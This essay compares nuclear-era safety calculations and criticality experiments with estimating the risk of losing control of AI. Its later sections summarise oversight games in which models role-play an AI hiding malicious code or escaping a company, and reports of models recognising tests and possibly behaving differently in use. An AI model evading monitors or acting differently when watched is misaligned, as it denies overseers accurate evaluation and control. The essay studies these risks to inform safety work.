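No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to a temperature of 10 MeV. The reaction products would escape from a small volume before they could heat it, so the physicists considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the sphere would therefore require the complete fission of more than 1,300 tonnes of either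 metal, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger sphere, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy, a process called Compton scattering.

The report's conclusion is more cautious than its numbers might suggest. It concedes that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world, and it calls further work "highly desirable". Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting a planet's oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as Earth's oceans contain and a bomb of about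 20 million megatons.

The later calculations strongly suggest that the danger was never real, but they can't show how much confidence was justified in July 1945.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay that presents the episode as a lesson for AI, praises the physicists for checking the worst case even during a war. The praise is partly deserved, because when a colleague raised an alarming possibility, a specialist examined it at once instead of dismissing it. But the checking took place in secret, among people who were building the bomb. Bethe also said that Compton, the senior man to whom Oppenheimer had taken the problem, never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's.

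### Compton's "three in a million"

Many accounts add that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for The American Weekly in 1959, after interviewing him. Later writers give figures that differ by up to a factor of ninety. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million as a limit the calculations had to meet. Horgan gives the number as the result of a calculation, "slightly less" than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the odds as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand.

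The number was a condition for going ahead with the test only if Compton chose it as a limit before seeing any calculation. If it was a result, it was only somebody's estimate of the risk, and we can't tell from it how much risk would have stopped the test.

There is little evidence that anyone calculated such a probability. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. LA-602 contains no probability, and its method doesn't produce one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 per cent under the stated assumptions. To turn that into odds, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely their assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much. Compton may have expressed a rough judgement as a number, or Buck may have misheard him. Buck's interview is weak support for the claim that the Manhattan Project worked to a numerical risk limit, because it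 took place fourteen years after the test and Bethe, who did the first calculation, disputed it.

A limit of three in a million would also have been less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die), not counting anyone born later.

The question came up in Germany too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given no final answer on whether scientists could control a chain reaction, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. But according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly abandoned its bomb by 1942 for logistical reasons, so this isn't a case of a government giving up a weapon because of a worst-case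 estimate.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7 as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke lithium-7 apart as well, producing tritium and more neutrons, and these reactions accounted for much of the extra yield. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the test as an example of model failure in *Probing the Improbable*. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model of this bomb left out an important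 reaction. They were also among the best-qualified people in the world and knew the stakes were high.

Bravo's yield was two and a half times the central prediction. An error of that size in the energy balance of LA-602 would have pushed the lowest safety factor below 1. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave each doubtful quantity its most dangerous plausible value, whereas the Bravo designers used their best estimate, which for lithium-7 was close to zero. If the designers had assumed the worst about lithium-7, they would probably have predicted a much larger explosion. A pessimistic calculation protects against errors in quantities its authors know to be uncertain, but not against a process they haven't thought of.

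### The chance that the argument is wrong

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, feared that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. In March 1946, before the test, he wrote to Bethe that even the best mind can't imagine everything that might happen in new territory. He added that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "appears exceedingly weak".

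Ord and colleagues turned that unease into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The decision to run the test depends on P(X), which also includes the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance (10⁻³) of being flawed, and the risk would be one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) if it were flawed. The total risk is then (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³), or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. This is roughly a hundred times the report's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, which raises the total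 to about one in a million.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the second row, the report's own figure is a thousand times smaller, but the overall risk is almost the same. In the last row, the overall risk falls by a factor of about ninety because a second, independent argument with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failure supports the first.

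The chance that a scientific argument is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. A calculation can contain a mistake, like the mixed units that cost NASA a Mars probe in 1999. A model can omit something, as happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Or the underlying theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

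One objection, that doubt about an argument should lower the risk estimate as often as it raises it, holds for middling probabilities. But when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel.

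The equation is a rule of probability, but its answer depends on a guess about the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. It is most useful for identifying when we learn almost nothing from a very low risk estimate, and when a second argument would help more than a more precise version of the first.

### The safety reviews for particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole or shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They also worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

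Physicists answered with the cosmic ray argument. Particles from space have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and both still exist. The argument had a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates in the Moon flies off at high speed, while a collider could make slow debris with time to react. For RHIC, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. The three used the number of stellar explosions astronomers see to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

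Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation of the risk. If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original bound. The case supports both sides, because experts had missed a real flaw in an important argument, but most of the evidence for safety survived the correction.

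In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three successive arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If that argument also failed, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars much faster, and astronomers can see old stars of that kind. Each argument covers the possibility that the one before it is wrong, which is how the overall risk falls in the last row of the table.

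Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With the figures from the first row of the table, a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would still give an overall risk of about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues thought that even the layered argument did not settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15 per cent, and they saw no grounds for assuming it was. Physicists could reasonably reply that a flaw in one layer would leave the others intact, so the risk given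 a flaw may be far below 0.15 per cent. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that record cannot rule out a risk as small as one in a million.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, now wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, define the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quoted him as saying that companies "have to calculate the percentage", and reported that his own calculation gave 90 per cent. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. According to gcoleman86's newsletter essay *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (2026), no AI company had published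 a Compton constant by July 2026.

Engels and colleagues offer a starting point for estimating the constant, though they do not estimate it themselves. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and Guard inspects the code. In another, the two role-play an AI's attempt to escape from a company. The researchers rated each model in each role using chess's Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then fitted lines showing how the ratings rise with a model's general ability.

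The lines give an estimate of how often oversight succeeds when people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. When the final Houdini was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate game, where a judge guessing at random would score 50. It was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0 per cent for the malicious code and 9.4 per cent for the escape story.

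These results give some indication of how oversight might weaken as the gap in ability grows, but they are far from an estimate of the probability of losing control of a real system. The researchers instructed the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and they note that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping. The failure rate in the escape story, 90.6 per cent, happens to be close to Tegmark's figure, but the paper doesn't present it as an estimate for real AI.

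The paper also gives an equation for how the pace of AI development affects the chance of keeping control. If each new generation of AI brings the same chance p of permanently losing control, and generations arrive at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With p at 1 per cent and a new generation every six months, that chance falls to one half after about 34 years. With p at 10 per cent, it takes just over three years. Doubling the interval doubles both times, even if the extra months make no generation safer. But p probably wouldn't stay constant, because each generation would be more capable than the last and safety methods would also change.

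A calculation like LA-602's would require much more information for AI. The physicists could define the disaster precisely as a self-sustaining reaction, and they knew the main ways in which air gains and loses energy. They hadn't measured the nitrogen reaction, but the size of a nucleus let them set an upper limit on it. An AI company would have to define loss of control, say what its future model could do, predict what the model would try to do once it could succeed, and know how often its safeguards would fail against that model. It would have to do this without any known law that sets an upper limit on how well an AI could deceive the people overseeing it.

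Recent work on AI oversight gives reasons to doubt that such a theory is close. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between the capabilities of AI and those of its overseers. It uses the ratio of the two as a measure of safety, which it calls "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". In one of its examples, preventing runaway growth in AI capability isn't enough for oversight to keep pace. The model suggests measuring how much oversight research gains from extra labour and how quickly it gets harder. These quantities would play roughly the role of the nitrogen cross section.

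A company can hardly calculate the failure rate of a safeguard it hasn't yet put in place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight (the kind of method Engels and colleagues modelled) in production. It also reports that nobody has demonstrated a safety case (a structured argument for acceptable safety) based on techniques for containing an AI that may be working against its developers.

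*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) goes further and argues that it is mathematically impossible for any procedure to predict the behaviour of every possible program, and therefore to certify for every program that it will do no harm. This is a limited objection to the Compton constant, because it applies to methods that must work for all programs, whereas a company needs an estimate, not a guarantee, for one system. The same limit applies to ordinary software, which people use every day without such a guarantee.

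The wide range of published opinions shows how little the evidence constrains the answer. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the probability negligible, while Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 20 per cent. They count Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, among those who think loss of control is the default outcome. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Hinton sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He could hold both views, since people could lose control of AI and survive. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These numbers often describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would not produce a Compton constant.

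The formula of Ord and colleagues can change low risk estimates proportionally far more than high ones. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but outsiders see a one-in-ten chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 per cent risk if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times what the company claimed. Suppose instead that Tegmark's 90 per cent estimate has an even chance of resting on a flawed argument, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if it does. The overall risk drops to 50 per cent, still far above any limit Compton is supposed to have set. While the theory remains this uncertain, a calculation could give a company good reason to stop, but it couldn't show that going ahead was safe.

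Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can partly check such figures against records of flights, component failures and minor accidents. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for estimates of rare catastrophes. If the reasoning behind an estimate also implies how often smaller accidents should happen, people can compare that rate with what actually happens. An AI company that published a Compton constant could also publish how often it expected its agents to leave their sandboxes, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders could compare that figure with the number of actual escapes.

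## Approaching a danger point in small steps

Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project could not test on a small scale whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they could build part of a reactor, measure it, and add more. Enrico Fermi's group did this in Chicago in the autumn of 1942. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi hoped the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, would settle basic questions about the design of the much larger reactors that were to make plutonium for bombs.

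### Building Chicago Pile-1

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small heap of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this chain reaction to continue. A larger heap loses a smaller share of its neutrons, and at the critical size the reaction just sustains itself.

Fermi's group worked up to that size gradually. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi said they first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. They then stacked the full pile in a rackets court under the stands of the university's stadium. It was a rough ball of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside, built in layers about ten centimetres thick. It contained about 350 tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium.

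*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report later declassified, describes how physicists monitored the neutrons in the pile. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. A second detector took readings throughout the day. The group didn't need to add a neutron source because uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself.

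### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

When k is 0.9, each starting neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons, including itself. The total rises to 100 when k is 0.99 and to 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the total has no limit and the pile is critical.

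M is hard to use as a warning because most of its rise comes just before k reaches 1. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the count by ten, and a further increase only a tenth as large multiplies it by ten again. Someone watching the count would see it climb faster and faster without knowing at what size of pile the reaction would run away. But 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. If the builders plot 1/M against the size of the pile, they can extend the line to zero and find the critical size before they reach it.

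Fermi plotted a version of 1/M. A bigger pile also contains more uranium giving off neutrons, so he corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, in centimetres, by the activity of the foil.

| Layers completed | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
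| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the figures for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53. A line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical point. The earlier estimate erred on the safe side, since it would have made the builders careful too soon. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official history of the bomb project, also plots the raw neutron count, in a graph it calls more dramatic but less useful.

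The measurements mattered because the materials multiplied neutrons a little better than earlier experiments had suggested. The group had planned a complete sphere of about 75 layers. If they had stacked all 75 without measuring, the pile would have passed the critical point with almost twenty layers to go.

Well before reaching layer 56, the group slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Once a day they took the strips out, measured how close the pile was to critical, and put them back. They stopped building at layer 57, one layer past the critical size, with the cadmium suppressing the reaction.

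### Delayed neutrons

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. At that value the neutron population doubles about every 1,155 generations, because 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,155 times is about 2. The danger depends on how long a generation lasts.

Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus almost instantly, but a few come later from its radioactive fragments. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, an early Los Alamos report, calls the two kinds "prompt" and "delayed", and explains that every reactor built up to then had depended partly on the delayed ones. In uranium, delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 per cent of the total and arrive about 13 seconds late on average.

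If all the neutrons had been prompt, a generation in the graphite pile would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, so the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. In one minute it would have grown by a factor of about four thousand trillion. The delayed neutrons, few as they are, raise the average generation to

(0.9935 × 0.001) + (0.0065 × 13) ≈ 0.086 seconds

and the doubling time to about 100 seconds. Fermi found that the pile actually doubled about once a minute. The simple average is a little too long because, in a growing reaction, the neutrons that arrive last contribute less.

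This protection ends once k passes about 1.0065, because prompt neutrons alone can then keep the reaction growing, and the doubling time drops sharply. Fermi's pile used less than a tenth of the margin between k = 1 and that limit.

### The rods and the shutdown plan

Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The pile also had two safety rods, held outside it by magnetic catches against the pull of weights. If any of three separate detectors registered a neutron count above a set limit, or the current to the magnets failed, the weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. A physicist with an axe stood ready to cut a rope and release another rod, and three men waited with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile if everything else failed.

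On 2 December the group pulled out the last strip in stages. As long as k stayed below 1, the count rose after each stage and then levelled off, so they could compare it with Fermi's prediction before going further. Fermi was confident enough of the next step to break for lunch first, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. That afternoon the count rose and did not level off. At a power of about half a watt, the automatic device pulled the safety rods in. Ten days later the group ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher, to keep radiation outside the building well below the accepted dose.

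### The 100-ton rehearsal

The Los Alamos scientists could not approach the Trinity test in small steps, because no smaller version of the bomb existed, but they rehearsed what they could. On 7 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, they blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive on a wooden platform near the site. They had put radioactive material from a reactor among the crates of explosive to see how an explosion would scatter it.

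The rehearsal with ordinary explosive let the scientists calibrate their blast gauges against a known amount of energy, and showed them that they needed better roads, more vehicles and better communications. But ordinary explosive does not undergo a nuclear chain reaction, so even a much larger stack could not have shown whether the plutonium bomb would work, or whether it might ignite the air. Similarly, an AI company that uses a harmless program to rehearse its response to a runaway agent might find faults in its own arrangements while learning nothing about the real agent.

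### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Experimenters at Los Alamos still had to find out how close a bomb's plutonium core was to critical. They surrounded a core with a reflector, a material that bounces escaping neutrons back into the metal, and added more of it until the core was almost critical. In principle they used the Chicago method of adding a little, counting neutrons and deciding whether to add more, but they placed the reflector by hand.

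On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram core. As he held the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that adding it would take the core past critical. He understood the warning and began to pull the brick away, but it slipped from his hand onto the middle of the assembly. Although he knocked it off at once, he died of radiation sickness 28 days later.

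The accident exposed a difference from the Chicago pile, where dropping a safety rod stopped the reaction, whereas dropping a brick in Daghlian's experiment started one. In response, Los Alamos forbade people to do dangerous experiments alone, but it still let them hold the reflector by hand.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin had a fatal accident with the same core. He had also worked on the Chicago pile, and his name is on the appendix to Fermi's report that describes its controls. On 21 May 1946 his colleague Alvin Graves, who had stood by in Chicago with the cadmium solution, asked him to demonstrate the method. Slotin said he would do it "in about two minutes". The physicist Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints the account Schreiber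 wrote a week later.

Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the core, with one edge resting on the shell below and the other on the tip of a screwdriver. Experimenters normally kept the shells apart with small spacers. Slotin preferred to remove them, and Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing so, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the shell off, probably in less than half a second, but he had already received a fatal dose and died nine days later. Seven other people were exposed.

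With his pile, Fermi had minutes to respond. Plutonium produces a smaller share of delayed neutrons than uranium, and in solid metal a neutron generation lasts far less than a millionth of a second, so once prompt neutrons could sustain the reaction, nobody could react in time. The only protection was to keep the gap from closing, and Slotin had taken out the shims that held it open. Wellerstein (2016) writes in *The blue flash* that Slotin removed one just before the slip. Schreiber defended his colleague, pointing out that the monitors were running, that Slotin had provided wedges, and that the people watching had agreed to the procedure by their silence.

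Wellerstein thinks it mattered that this was an unplanned demonstration before an audience, though he calls the idea speculation. Malenfant, writing in the style of a modern incident report, blames the managers more, calling them negligent for not requiring effective controls after the earlier accidents. Los Alamos already knew a safer way to work. In an experiment nicknamed the Dragon, people behind a concrete wall dropped a uranium slug through a ring of uranium compound. The assembly became more than critical for an instant, and then the slug fell out the other side.

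After Slotin's accident, the laboratory suspended all assembly by hand until it could build a remote facility. It opened the new building in 1947, with the controls about a quarter of a mile away.

Even with remote operation, Los Alamos had eight more accidental chain reactions in its reactors and criticality experiments between 1949 and 1962. The emergency shutdown caused one of them, in February 1951, when the device that lifted one uranium cylinder out of a tank made it swing towards another. That reaction produced about ten times as many fissions as the one that killed Daghlian, but nobody received a dose. None of the eight killed anyone, though a separate accident in the laboratory's plutonium-processing work killed a man in 1958. According to a letter in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Lest We Forget*, the site went from 1948 to 1973 without a disabling injury.

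### Do the accidents show that regulation fails?

In September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* cited the plutonium that killed the two men, now called the "demon core", in an argument about AI. States developed nuclear technology, which made it easier to control than AI in private hands, but accidents still happened. According to the article, this suggests that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety.

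The argument conflates government control with regulation. In 1946 the government owned the laboratory and the plutonium, but no outside regulator inspected Slotin's work, and Malenfant finds no evidence that the laboratory had adopted written procedures for it. The accidents therefore show what can happen when experts make their own rules as they go, but they can't show how well regulation works because there was hardly any to test.

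Later experience is better evidence, and much of it supports the opposite conclusion. As of October 2020, the last accidental chain reaction in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). The society credits technical standards, closer oversight, sturdier designs and the sharing of lessons. It can't say how much each contributed, and it publishes the standards itself. Two other articles from 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* and Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, use nuclear history to argue for scrutiny by competitors as well as governments.

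Some evidence supports the sceptics. When a worker died at a fuel plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964, the plant had been open for 131 days and no regulator had visited it. In 1997 a researcher at Sarov in Russia died after assembling a uranium sphere while working alone, which his laboratory's rules forbade. Rules that nobody enforces may protect people no better than having none, which is a reason to inspect AI companies rather than leave them alone.

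### Could AI training work the same way?

The approach to criticality in Chicago was safe because four conditions held. The neutron count changed before the pile became dangerous, it changed smoothly enough for Fermi to predict the danger point, the reaction grew slowly enough to stop, and the group followed its procedure. If any of these conditions had failed, the small steps could have led to an accident. AI training meets some of them better than others.

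#### Something to measure

AI developers can measure how well a model predicts text, how many programming problems it solves and how long it can work without help, but none of these measures has a known danger point. Fermi knew that a pile would run away above k = 1, whatever it was made of, but no one has shown that a model becomes uncontrollable at a particular test score. When companies set capability thresholds, they choose a level at which to take more care. This is useful, but it doesn't establish where the danger begins.

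*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book on AI, describes an experiment with few of the safety measures that people now expect. Fermi's group ran it inside a major city because a building farther out was behind schedule, and Arthur Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile did no harm because Fermi understood it. Nobody understands AI nearly as well, they argue, so inspectors and rulebooks would not make it safe.

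The small steps in Fermi's pile experiment depended on theory. Without it, nobody would have known to plot the reciprocal of the count, or that delayed neutrons would allow time to respond. But the experiment had other protections too. Fermi's report describes several independent ways to stop the reaction, and his group could tell from the daily counts that the pile would become critical well before they finished the planned sphere. Slotin's death is even harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding kept such experiments safe. He understood chain reactions about as well as anyone alive, but a pair of shims would have protected him better than that knowledge did.

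Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that Fermi might have been wrong, and that an unknown effect that appeared only at higher power could have contaminated part of Chicago. They think the wartime stakes may have justified that risk, partly because the experiment could not have destroyed humanity, but they do not think the same of AI.

The reactor suggests a measurement that AI companies could try. Suppose each month of research progress produces AI tools that save enough work to add k more months of progress, which produces better tools in turn. With k at 0.5, the total is two months of progress for each month of unaided work, and with k at 0.9 it is ten. If this multiple were climbing, a company could plot its reciprocal and estimate when it would reach zero. Real research is messier, since k may fall as the easy improvements run out, and there is no agreed unit of progress. Still, a company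 would learn more from a rough estimate than from its researchers' sense that they are working faster.

#### Smooth change or sudden jumps

Fermi could extend his line because the trend stayed smooth between layers 45 and 56. Researchers disagree about whether AI abilities can be predicted in the same way. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that larger language models had abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring.

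A model's score on a whole task can rise sharply while its skill at each step improves gradually. In a ten-step task where one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Like plotting 1/M, this remedy involves tracking a quantity that changes steadily. It works if the developer knows what the steps are. But many dangerous tasks really are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten stages may do little damage, while one that completes all ten may do a great deal. A developer would get almost no warning from testing only for completed attacks, and none if it hadn't thought of that kind of attack.

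#### Measurements that the model can influence

Tests of AI may be less reliable than measurements with a neutron counter, which don't change how uranium behaves. Developers and outside testers have reported that some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has warned that a model might aim for a good score under test and behave quite differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

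Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave worse outside it. But if more capable models are more likely to recognise tests, the error in the results also grows, making the models look safer than they are. The Chicago experiment would have had a similar fault if its counter had undercounted by more as the pile approached critical. Fermi's line would then have put the critical layer too high, and the group would have kept stacking past the real one.

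#### Time to react

Developers can stop a training run at any moment, and most runs take weeks or months, so they seem to have enough time to react. But the time between generations of AI could shrink. In the pile, the delayed neutrons, less than one in a hundred, set the pace of the whole reaction. In AI research the slow parts are probably people checking results, factories making chips and long training runs. As long as any of these remains necessary, it limits the speed of the whole process. If AI also takes over the human checking, development could speed up sharply even though each improvement is no larger than before. Amodei's proposed waiting period would deliberately restore a delay.

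Stopping a training run also doesn't help against a model that has already copied itself elsewhere or an agent that does its damage in minutes. For those cases, developers need safeguards more like the safety rods, which went in automatically.

#### Discipline

Daghlian and Slotin had counters, training and a procedure that worked when people followed it. Their accidents happened partly because people had become used to treating a dangerous step as routine. Robinson fears something similar at his former company, which he wrote "springs from one launch to the next" without taking the care he believes it needs. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of backup keep one person's error from causing a disaster.

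Robinson is one former employee describing one company, and OpenAI's staff may see it differently. But his remedy doesn't depend on whether they are careless. Malenfant recommends that every experiment have at least two independent safety devices, each designed to leave the experiment safe if the device fails, and that someone else check each step towards criticality before the next. An AI company could adopt both rules without knowing where the danger point is. It could require two separate systems to allow an agent's internet access, so that a fault in either would cut the agent off, and have people outside the training team confirm the test results before a run continued.

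## Testing parts in sequence or the whole at once

Fermi's group could add a layer to the pile, take a reading and then decide whether to add another. Rocket engineers can't take such small steps, because a rocket flies or fails within minutes of ignition, but they can choose how much of a new rocket to test at once. In 1963 NASA chose to test all three stages of the Saturn V, its Moon rocket, together on the first flight.

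### The argument over the Saturn V

Wernher von Braun's team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that they had started the smaller Saturn I this way, with a dummy second stage on its first flight in October 1961. Under the plan in force in 1963, the first Saturn V would fly in March 1966 with a working first stage and two inert stages above it, and another would fly four months later with two working stages. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled expecting at least ten uncrewed flights, and a Moon landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight.

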